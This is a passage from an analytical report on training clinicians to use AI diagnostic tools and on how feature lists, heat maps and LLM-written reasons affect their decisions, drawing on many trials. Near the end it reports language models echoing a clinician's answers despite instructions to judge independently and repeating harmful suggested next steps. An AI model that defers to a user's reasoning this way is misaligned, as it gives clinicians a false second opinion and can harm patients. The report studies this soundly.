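A clinician who remembers a fact about a tool but can't apply it needs practice rather than another document. Training can provide that practice, but it ranges from a lecture on language models to an afternoon of reading X-rays with a classifier that sometimes fails. The EU requires support for AI literacy but lets hospitals and providers choose the kind of training. The table separates four kinds of training by the errors each could correct.

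| Training | Belief errors it could correct | Updating errors it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | False beliefs about AI as a whole, such as that a fluent answer must be right | Misreading sensitivity as the probability of disease, if the course teaches probability |
| Instruction about one tool | False beliefs about that tool's data, inputs and accuracy | Few, unless it includes worked examples |
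| Warnings about over-reliance | The belief that the tool hardly ever fails | Giving every output too much weight |
| Practice on cases with feedback, including cases where the tool fails | False beliefs about how often and where the tool fails | Giving outputs too much or too little weight, or counting shared evidence twice |

A warning is the cheapest of these and the easiest to get wrong. In the earlier example of a tool that was right about 90% of patients, the clinician followed the tool in 272 disagreements over difficult patients, and the tool was right in 216 of them. If a warning made the clinician reject the tool's answer in a random tenth of those disagreements, they would avoid about 6 errors and make about 22 new ones. A warning helps if users were following the tool too often, or if it makes them assess the patient more carefully instead of just doubting the output.

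### What 20 hours of training did not prevent

Evaluations of general AI courses often rely on participants' self-reports. In *Beyond the Black Box*, internal medicine residents spent 30 minutes questioning a language model about a fictional patient and learning how to appraise its answers. The share who felt confident appraising AI output rose from 60% to 80%, and the share who worried about inaccurate predictions rose from 70% to 89%. The surveys didn't test whether the residents had become better at finding errors.

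Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested physicians' diagnostic decisions in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians had access to the original versions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

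Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers. The rubric, set out in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and the next steps. Physicians with the original recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (margin of error about 8 to 20). These averages include the three cases without inserted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

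The trial can't show whether the training worked, because every physician received it. It measures only how bad advice affects trained physicians, who lost 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the course prevented almost half the harm. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost only 8, it did harm, perhaps by making physicians too sure that they could spot a mistake. The results fit all three possibilities, but they do show that 20 hours of training wasn't enough to protect these physicians. Measuring the effect of the course would require four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each split between sound and flawed advice. A later trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, which tested accuracy cues, also included only trained physicians.

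An earlier trial by Qazi's group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also included only physicians who had taken AI training. Of the 58 participants, those who could use GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The paper concludes that there is a "critical need for AI education", but the result is evidence for access to the model, since only access differed between the groups.

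That earlier trial also complicates the case for teaching more scepticism. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so some of them may have underused good advice. The gap may overstate this, because the rubric rewards thorough lists of evidence, which a language model produces easily. LUMS reports that the physicians still outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and context that the AI had missed. A course that only made physicians more doubtful would probably have helped in the trial with inserted errors and done harm in this one.

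### Whether the problem is AI or wrong information

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that the result of the ChatGPT error trial resembles the known effect of any inaccurate information. In their view, some physicians will do worse when given a wrong suggestion, whatever its source.

There is a good case against calling the effect automation bias. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, and when Gaube and colleagues labelled identical advice as human or AI, the label made no significant difference to accuracy. The trial also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether recommendations with errors in half the cases were worse than none. Some of the physicians' deference may have been reasonable, because their experience of ChatGPT would not have led them to expect serious errors that often.

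Despite that objection, the error trial shows that training didn't stop the AI's errors from lowering physicians' scores, whatever made those errors persuasive. According to LUMS, the 20-hour course used in the earlier trial taught physicians to recognise when the AI gets things wrong, and the error trial's registration describes similar teaching on how to evaluate output. The physicians could also check the output against the case itself and other resources.

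If Zwaan and colleagues are right, the courses may need different content, because lessons about how language models work would do little against a general weakness for plausible suggestions. Physicians would need practice in testing a proposed diagnosis against the patient's findings, which depends more on medical knowledge than on knowledge of AI. Of the 148 medical students in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, only 56% knew enough about the subject to appraise a language model's answers about it.

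### Students who changed their minds

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits to 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun their clinical placements. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94.

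The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those who had improved and those who had got worse both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy hadn't changed. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful influence.

That goes a little beyond the ratings, which measured how much students thought the AI had influenced them, not whether they thought the influence was good. A student who switched to a worse answer because of the chatbot and then reported a strong influence was answering accurately. These students may have been more aware of the AI's influence than the US physicians in Ryan and colleagues' survey, who underreported its effect on their decisions. But this awareness doesn't protect users unless they can also tell when the AI shouldn't have changed their minds.

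As in the ChatGPT trial, everyone had the lecture, so its effect is unknown. The chatbot's benefit is also uncertain, because the largest gains came from students who started with the lowest scores. These students had the most room to improve and might have done better on a second attempt anyway. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such exercises with a teacher-led discussion. Unlike the ratings, this could show each student whether the chatbot had helped.

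### Teaching one tool, and warning about all of them

Instruction about a particular tool can correct mistakes that a general course would not cover. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, used a tool that marks nodules on lung scans and labels them benign or malignant. When the tool displayed "high" confidence that a nodule was malignant, it had only a 38% chance of being right. A radiologist who took "high" to mean nearly certain would be wrong, and one sentence of instruction could correct the mistake.

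All 20 radiologists in the study completed a tutorial on the tool's abilities and common pitfalls, with three example scans that included an obvious cancer, false alarms and missed nodules. Half of them also answered four questions and received feedback. Both groups understood the tool better afterwards. The questions did not significantly affect how often radiologists changed their assessments after seeing the tool's output, or how confident they were.

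This is weak evidence that understanding doesn't affect decisions. Only ten radiologists took each version of the tutorial, and no group went without one. Counting changes also doesn't show whether they were improvements. All the patients had lung cancer, so the study couldn't show whether a tutorial helps radiologists dismiss a false alarm in a healthy person.

Larger experiments have tested attempts to change attitudes. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to read 15 mammograms and score each breast on the standard scale of suspicion, which gave 2,760 decisions. The researchers prepared the 30 suggested scores themselves and made 8 of them wrong, but the radiologists believed the scores came from a real AI. Radiologists gave the correct score 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of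 the time when it was wrong.

Before starting, some of the radiologists watched a video in which experts described AI's potential in medicine, its pitfalls, or both, while others watched no video. Separately, the researchers presented the AI's suggestions with no explanation, a heatmap, or a heatmap and a chart of the features behind the score. Neither the videos nor the explanations significantly affected radiologists' errors.

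The seven groups averaged only about 13 radiologists each, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers may also have hidden an effect by averaging errors in a way that let scores that were too high cancel out scores that were too low. This must have happened when they compared radiologists with more and less experience of AI, because the average error in both groups was about 0.05 points even though 36% of all decisions were wrong. If they compared the video groups in the same way, a warning that stopped radiologists from following wrong suggestions would have barely changed the average, because half of those suggestions were too high and half were too low.

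A warning can also fail because the user already believes what it is meant to teach. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, in which standard warnings that ChatGPT is fallible did not meaningfully change how medical students responded to its feedback on their diagnoses. The students gave that feedback less weight than people usually give to advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that further warnings have hardly any effect once a source has so little credibility.

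Research outside medicine is mixed on whether training helps. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which pilots did better than a control group after researchers told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify what the system told them. Working as a crew instead of alone didn't help. The two findings are compatible if instruction reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Encouraging people to verify also gives them something to do, whereas a video about AI's pitfalls may only change how they feel about AI.

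### Practice with a tool that fails

The clearest experiments on practice come from process control, where operators supervise a largely automatic system. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid missed two of ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

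In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in practice, but in a hospital such a failure might harm a patient.

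The benefit of practising with missed alarms did not extend to false diagnoses. For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, people who had encountered false diagnoses in practice checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. Radiologists who practise with a tool that marks harmless shadows may therefore be no better at finding cancers the tool misses.

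The narrowness of this effect suggests that practice works mainly by correcting beliefs. Two missed alarms are much better evidence about the aid's alarms than about its diagnoses, so someone who updated correctly would mainly change their mind about the alarms. Bahner and colleagues regard such specific trust as desirable. But the experiment doesn't show that people have to experience a failure to believe it can happen. The warned group was told only that failures might occur, while the practice group saw the aid miss two faults in ten. A third group that read "it misses about two faults in ten" would have shown whether practice adds anything to the same information.

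Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), looked at how long the effect lasts, with 88 students and a newer version of the simulation. Half of them saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one. These are the numbers who accepted it:

| Correct diagnoses just before the wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
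|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, an early failure cut the share of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%, but almost all of that difference came from the shorter session. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by only one student, so there is little evidence that the protection lasts even two hours. Students who had seen a failure did keep checking more of the relevant readings throughout the longer session (97%, compared with 92% for the others), even though their trust in the aid gradually recovered. Neither experiment tested anyone weeks or months later.

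Some students accepted the wrong diagnosis even after checking it. Of the 11 who accepted it, 5 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and 4 of those 5 couldn't correctly report what they had just looked at. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It is closest to what Hullman and colleagues count as misreading the display, rather than a false belief about the aid or a mistake in combining evidence. Clinicians required to open a scan before accepting a tool's answer could miss errors in the same way.

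### Choosing the practice cases

Showing users an aid's failures during training could also make them rely on it too little. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that malfunctions in automated driving reduced trust only temporarily, and that clear information beforehand prevented the drop. Lower trust did no obvious harm in the spacecraft simulation, because a student who doubted the aid could check the gauges to see whether it was right. A radiologist who doubts a classifier can look at the X-ray again but has no gauge that shows the right answer. Clinicians who doubt an aid are therefore more likely to give all its outputs less weight, including the correct ones.

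If the tool never fails on the practice cases, users learn to expect too much of it. Dratsch and colleagues relied on this effect when they made their first ten mammogram suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Choosing practice cases at random doesn't solve the problem, because with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, 36% of random sets of 20 cases would contain no failures.

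A trainer therefore has to add failures to the practice cases, but clinicians will then overestimate the tool's error rate unless the trainer also tells them the true one. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, but both are 60% in the practice set. A clinician who estimates a 30% probability of infection should raise it to 79% after a positive result. A clinician who took the practice figures as the true ones would raise it only to 39% and, with a treatment threshold of 60%, would withhold an antibiotic that the patient should have.

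People can learn quickly from practice if they find out the right answer each time. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy over a few rounds with immediate feedback. Feedback this prompt and clear may be rare outside an experiment, according to the paper.

Clinicians who lack training on a tool find other ways to judge it. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 nurses, physicians and other staff at two US hospitals about CONCERN, a tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Many judged its accuracy by whether it agreed with their own impression of the patient, and trusted it less when it didn't. Some treated the prediction as just one piece of information and didn't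 mind when it differed from their view. Clinicians who judge a tool by agreement will trust it less when it catches something they missed, and more when it makes the same mistake they do.

Agreement between the nurse and the tool is a particularly poor test for CONCERN, because the tool uses what nurses write and how often they record vital signs. Worried nurses record more, and the tool detects this. One nurse told Schwartz and colleagues that a red score could be evidence that a patient needed intervention. If the score is red partly because of that nurse's own notes, treating it as separate evidence is correlation neglect. Staff were trained on CONCERN before the interviews, and it would be useful for such training to explain this overlap.

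Patient outcomes are better feedback for clinicians than agreement with the AI, but clinicians' treatment choices can make those outcomes hard to interpret, as in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. Hospitals could avoid this problem by mixing practice cases with known answers into ordinary work.

### Finding the harmful belief first

Most training gives everyone the same lesson. Nyberg and colleagues propose starting from what each user believes, with an audit before a hospital introduces a prognostic tool:

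1. Ask the future users what they believe about how doctors treated past patients, what those patients were like, what happened to them and how well the treatment works, and how sure they are of each.
2. Simulate each user's decisions with and without the tool, using the 2-Step Agent.
3. Find the users whose simulated patients do worse with the tool, and the belief responsible.
4. Adapt those users' training to correct that belief.

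Three hypothetical clinicians choose doses in the chemotherapy simulation, where past patients of average weight received 12 units and the right dose is always 20. All three start with the right estimate of the drug's effect and differ only in their beliefs about past doses. Each gives 20 units instead of 10 if the expected gain is more than five months.

| Believed past dose | Expected gain without the tool | Expected gain with the tool | Dose chosen with the tool |
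|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units (correct) | 10 months | 10 months | 20 units |
| 18 units | 10 months | 6.7 months | 20 units |
| 30 units | 10 months | 4 months | 10 units |

The audit would identify the third clinician, whose patients would lose ten months of life, and show that this clinician needs to be taught about past doses. The second clinician is also wrong, but not by enough to change the decision. The audit's main attraction is that it could find the one fact that matters to a particular user, whereas a document has to list every fact that might matter to someone.

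It would work only if real clinicians resembled simulated ones in several ways. For example, they would need beliefs about past treatment that they could express as numbers. A clinician who had never thought about the question might make up a number, and even considered answers can predict behaviour poorly, as Kostopoulou and colleagues found when they asked GPs about fruitless referrals.

Clinicians would also need to update roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption needs validating. Suppose the third clinician gives the tool little weight and moves only a quarter of the way from 10 months to 4. The expected gain is then 8.5 months, the patient gets the right dose, and the audit has raised a false alarm. Missing a real problem is more serious. A clinician with correct beliefs who counts shared evidence twice would pass the audit, because the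 simulation leaves out that error, and would then make bad decisions. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists seemed both to underweight AI advice and to count shared evidence twice, so both audit failures are plausible.

Correcting a clinician's belief helps only if it also changes what the clinician does. The Danish physicians knew that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result, but knowing this did not change their estimates.

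The hospital also has to know how doctors treated past patients and how well the treatment works before it can say which beliefs are false and which simulated patients do worse. This is feasible for a drug that has been tested in large trials. But the audit matters most where the evidence is weak, and there the hospital may know little more than the clinicians it is auditing.

A hospital could check the audit before relying on it. The hospital would ask clinicians about their beliefs, predict their decisions on a set of written cases, and then have them decide those cases with and without the tool. If the predictions were accurate, it would give the correction to a random selection of the at-risk clinicians and compare their decisions on new cases with those of the other at-risk clinicians, both immediately and some months later.

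## Explanations of individual outputs

A clinician who knows everything in a tool's documentation may still not know whether a particular output is wrong, or how much of it rests on evidence they have already considered. An explanation of the output could help with both, or it could help with neither and only make the output more convincing.

Suppose the clinician in the urinary infection example has raised the estimated probability of infection from 30% to 45% after a positive dipstick, and then sees a positive result from an AI tool of the same accuracy. If an explanation shows that the tool relied almost entirely on the dipstick, the estimate should stay at about 45% and the clinician should withhold the antibiotic. If it shows that the tool relied on separate evidence in old records that the clinician hasn't read, the estimate should rise to about 61% and the clinician should prescribe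 the antibiotic. The Danish experiment gives reason for caution, because its physicians knew about this kind of overlap but didn't use that knowledge.

To expose a mistake, an explanation has to look different when the tool is wrong. A likelihood ratio measures how different:

likelihood ratio of a plausible explanation = share of right outputs that have one / share of wrong outputs that have one

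Suppose a tool is right about 80% of patients. The table shows how far a clinician should trust its output after reading the explanation.

| Explanation looks plausible for | Chance the output is right if it looks plausible | Chance the output is right if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of right outputs, 30% of wrong ones | 92% | 36% |
| 90% of right outputs, 85% of wrong ones | 81% | 73% |

Explanations that usually look odd when the output is wrong give clinicians a good reason to check it. If a tool's explanations look plausible almost every time, they are nearly worthless, and a clinician who finds them reassuring is responding to persuasion instead of evidence. That reassurance may be a belief error, since clinicians can hardly know how often a tool's mistakes come with plausible explanations. Developers could measure and report this rate.

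### Feature lists, heat maps and written reasons

For tools that work from laboratory results and records, the usual explanation is a list of the inputs that mattered most. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, describe SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) as particularly common. SHAP takes the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for a given patient, and divides it among the inputs. If the average is 20% and the patient's figure is 40%, the list might add 12 percentage points for the dipstick result and 10 for an earlier infection, and subtract 2 for the patient's age.

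A feature list describes the model's calculation, but it is easy to mistake for an account of the patient. For example, a list for PREDICT could show blood-pressure medication as raising someone's risk, even though that entry mostly reflects which patients doctors chose to treat. Counterfactual explanations, which show how a patient's results would have to differ for the prediction to change, also need caution. Changing a blood result will change the model's output but won't necessarily help the patient.

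Image classifiers usually come with a heat map, often made with Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result. The map doesn't show what the model detected there, so a bright patch over the lung could mean pneumonia, fluid or a stray wire. Other tools retrieve past images with the same diagnosis for the clinician to compare.

A language model can also write reasons in ordinary sentences. These are the easiest explanations to read, but the model that writes them may not be the one that made the prediction. In that case, it can only write a justification for an answer that another system has already given. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke's warning about explanations generated after the fact applies most strongly here, because the stated reasons need not match any of the evidence the classifier used.

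Developers rarely check whether these explanations help. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% included feedback from healthcare professionals on them.

### Explanations attached to wrong advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose an antidepressant in 17 scenarios. Twelve scenarios included a recommendation that the researchers presented as a machine-learning model's output, and the other five had none. A third of the recommendations were wrong. Some came with a list of four features of the patient's history, some with prescribing rules written by experts, and some with a placebo explanation, which was only a statement that the recommendation was based on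 the patient's diagnostic codes. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best).

Clinicians averaged 0.357 without a recommendation. With one, they averaged:

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

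The feature list was the only explanation with which wrong advice pushed scores significantly below 0.357. This doesn't show that feature lists make wrong advice more harmful, because the difference between 0.262 with the feature list and 0.298 with no explanation could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that wrong advice did harm overall and that no explanation reliably prevented it.

The explanations had little chance to do better. The researchers had made up the recommendations, so clinicians could notice that a drug didn't suit the patient, such as venlafaxine for someone with hypertensive heart disease, but they couldn't find a flaw in the model by reading the list. Many clinicians also seem to have ignored the tool, in which case an explanation could do little to change their decisions. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended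 drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who weren't familiar with it at all.

A later experiment tested explanations that did contain a visible flaw. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the notes and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers had trained some of the AI models in the study to be biased. One predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted the bones, whose density indicates age, instead of the lungs.

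Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points when they saw a model's prediction.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and even that could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a 3-point loss to a 7-point gain. Heat maps might therefore undo a good part of the harm, but not all of it.

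These clinicians may have reasoned sensibly. A clinician can recognize the bias from a bright collarbone on a heat map only by knowing that the model must have used the bone and that this is a reason to distrust the result. A clinician who thinks heat maps are always a little blurred would reasonably ignore the bright area. Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and "what the explanation is communicating". If they followed the biased model because they lacked this understanding, a short lesson with examples of bad heat maps should help. If clinicians still followed the model after the lesson, the problem would be how they use what they know.

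Heat maps helped little in two other studies. In the mammography experiment, they made no significant difference to radiologists' errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not significantly higher. Haas and colleagues cite a more favourable study, in which radiologists with heat maps were more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer. But the radiologists with heat maps also overruled the AI less often when it was wrong.

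### Explanations that a clinician can check

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a second experiment by the *Do as AI say* team, in which all the advice was correct. Half of the X-rays also had arrows pointing to the abnormality. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among 117 physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Among 106 radiologists, the gain was 3.4 points, perhaps because they were usually right without the arrows, and could have been due to chance.

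Since the advice was always correct, the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with the advice. The experiment therefore shows that the arrows made physicians agree with correct advice more often, but it can't show whether arrows would also have made them agree more often with wrong advice. The arrows always pointed to the right place because a senior radiologist had drawn them, whereas a model's heat map may highlight the wrong place.

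There is still a reason to expect arrows to help more than feature lists. Unlike a list of weights, an arrow gives the physician a place to look, and what they see there is evidence about the patient that doesn't depend on trusting the tool. This should matter most when the abnormality is easy to overlook, and on the hardest X-ray in the experiment the arrows seemed to help even the radiologists considerably.

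### Why clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor guide

Developers often judge explanations by asking users what they think of them. Haas and colleagues showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of the same prediction about a patient with heart failure, and most preferred SHAP because its graph was intuitive. This preference is useful to designers but doesn't show that the explanation would improve the patient's treatment.

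Nagendran, Festor and colleagues compared opinions with behaviour in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to each choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients with sepsis. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no extra information, what colleagues had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or those doses with a list of the features behind them. The AI's suggestion shifted the average fluid dose by 90 ml an hour on its own and by 85 ml an hour with the feature list. For the vasopressor, the two shifts were the same.

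The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained suggestions. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. But adherence is also a flawed measure, because a good explanation should make doctors follow sound suggestions more and poor ones less, and these effects could cancel out. Sepsis treatment has no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether that happened.

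Some of the doctors complained that the listed features weren't physiologically plausible. The model may have been wrong, or it may have found a pattern doctors don't know about, and finding such patterns is one reason to use AI. A clinician who accepts only explanations that fit their existing beliefs will reject some outputs that could have taught them something. Explanations may therefore increase dependence on prior beliefs, because two clinicians who disagree about the disease will also disagree about which explanations make sense.

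### Reasons written by a language model

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four displays of an image classifier's prediction and confidence: on their own, with a heat map, with similar images, or with reasons written by the language model GPT-4V. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department.

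In one experiment, 623 members of the public decided whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. Participants were right 69.7% of the time unaided and 75.8% with AI, but the effect depended on the display and on whether the AI was right. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
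| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons produced both the largest gains and the largest losses. Xu told Columbia that fluency can make an answer "feel more reasonable without making it more correct". The reasons influenced readers even when dermatologists rated them as poor. They rarely described anything that wasn't in the image. In one case, the classifier had mistaken an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match. A lay reader would have trouble seeing why that didn't settle the diagnosis.

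The losses look worse than the gains partly because participants had more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct. If they would have been right about 70% of the time on both sets of images, wrong reasons lowered accuracy by 21 of a possible 70 points and right reasons raised it by 13 of a possible 30, so right reasons were more persuasive by that measure. Overall accuracy was also highest with written reasons, though the differences between the displays weren't significant. If people responded in the same way to a less accurate AI, written reasons would lead to higher accuracy than a bare prediction as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. However, accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally, and most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

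In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each image without a list of options. They were right only 11.5% of the time unaided, and AI raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors because they can test an explanation against their own knowledge.

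The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because a group that is right 11.5% of the time has little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but their score doesn't change. Counting how often the physicians adopted the AI's wrong answers would be a better test than measuring their accuracy. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

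Relying too little on the AI may have been a larger problem than relying on it too much. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only about 33% of the time after they had seen its answer. When any of their three diagnoses could count, they were right about 60% of the time, so many of the physicians had added the AI's answer to their list without putting it first.

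Written reasons helped the physicians least, by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction", but the difference could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw written reasons were, however, better at knowing when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This is useful because a physician who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can order a test or ask a dermatologist.

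### Committing to a judgment before seeing the output

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Some gave their own answer first and then saw the AI's. Others saw the AI's answer first and later reconsidered their decision with it hidden. Under Bayes' rule, the order makes no difference because multiplying the odds gives the same result either way. The order matters only if it changes how much weight people give to each source.

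Clinicians may give too much weight to the AI's answer if they see it first, or to their own estimate if they commit to one before seeing the AI's. In the urinary infection example, either bias was enough to reverse a decision.

In both of Xu and colleagues' experiments, final accuracy was about the same whether the participant or the AI answered first. But more participants were "deferential" when the AI went first, meaning they were right only on images where the AI was right. Among physicians who saw written reasons, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. Xu and colleagues call this "clear evidence" for asking clinicians to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

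That claim is too strong. The 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 percentage points amounts to three or four people. The measure also works poorly for such a hard task. Each physician saw two or three images on which the AI was wrong. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI completely has roughly a 70% to 80% chance of misreading all of them, and would then count as deferential. This also helps explain why Xu and colleagues found that deferential physicians had been less accurate to begin with.

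Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional decision first were less likely to agree with the AI's advice, whether or not it was right, and found it less useful. Committing first seems to have reduced the AI's influence without making the radiologists better at judging when to accept its advice.

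The trial in *From Tool to Teammate* slightly favours showing the AI's answer first. Its 70 US physicians worked on 254 written cases and scored 85% when a customised GPT-4's opinion came first and 82% when it came second, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored close to 90% and unaided physicians 75%, so being drawn towards its answer usually helped, but the result might reverse with a weaker tool.

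The comparison also partly reflected the AI's behaviour, because when it went second it tended to repeat the physicians' answers, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A physician whose first idea was wrong could therefore receive the same idea back as an apparent second opinion.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight language models, with and without a simulated clinician's reasoning. Reasoning that included the right diagnosis made the models 20.4 points more likely to list it, though some of that gain was simple copying. When the reasoning left out the right diagnosis, the models were 5.4 points less likely to list it on average, but the drop varied widely. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. The models also repeated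 some of the clinician's harmful suggestions for next steps. Telling a model that the clinician was unsure recovered much of the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way.

A simple way to protect both judgments is to have the clinician and the tool answer separately, with neither shown the other's answer until both have finished. An image classifier already answers separately because it never receives the clinician's opinion, but a language model would need to be given the case without that opinion. The clinician's first answer then remains independent evidence about the patient, which a colleague or an algorithm could combine with the tool's answer. The hospital could also use that first answer to check whether the clinician began with a false belief.

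Clinicians who make their own judgment before seeing the AI's can still cling to a wrong answer. In studies that asked for a first judgment, clinicians have varied widely in how far they then moved. GPs estimating cancer risk went about halfway to the algorithm's figure, but the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment rarely gave up a wrong diagnosis for the AI's right one. The form of the answer may explain some of this difference, since a GP can raise an estimate from 30% to 45% without admitting a mistake, while a dermatologist has to abandon the disease they named. This is only a guess, because neither study varied the order or form of the answer, but it would be easy to test.

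### Showing the evidence or combining it

Software could also combine the clinician's estimate with the AI's. The clinician would enter an estimate, and the tool would return a single probability that allowed for any overlap in the evidence behind them, without displaying the separate signals. The Danish physicians' failure to discount a dipstick result that the AI had already used is a good reason to do this. In the urinary infection example, physicians would see 45% and no separate dipstick result to count again.

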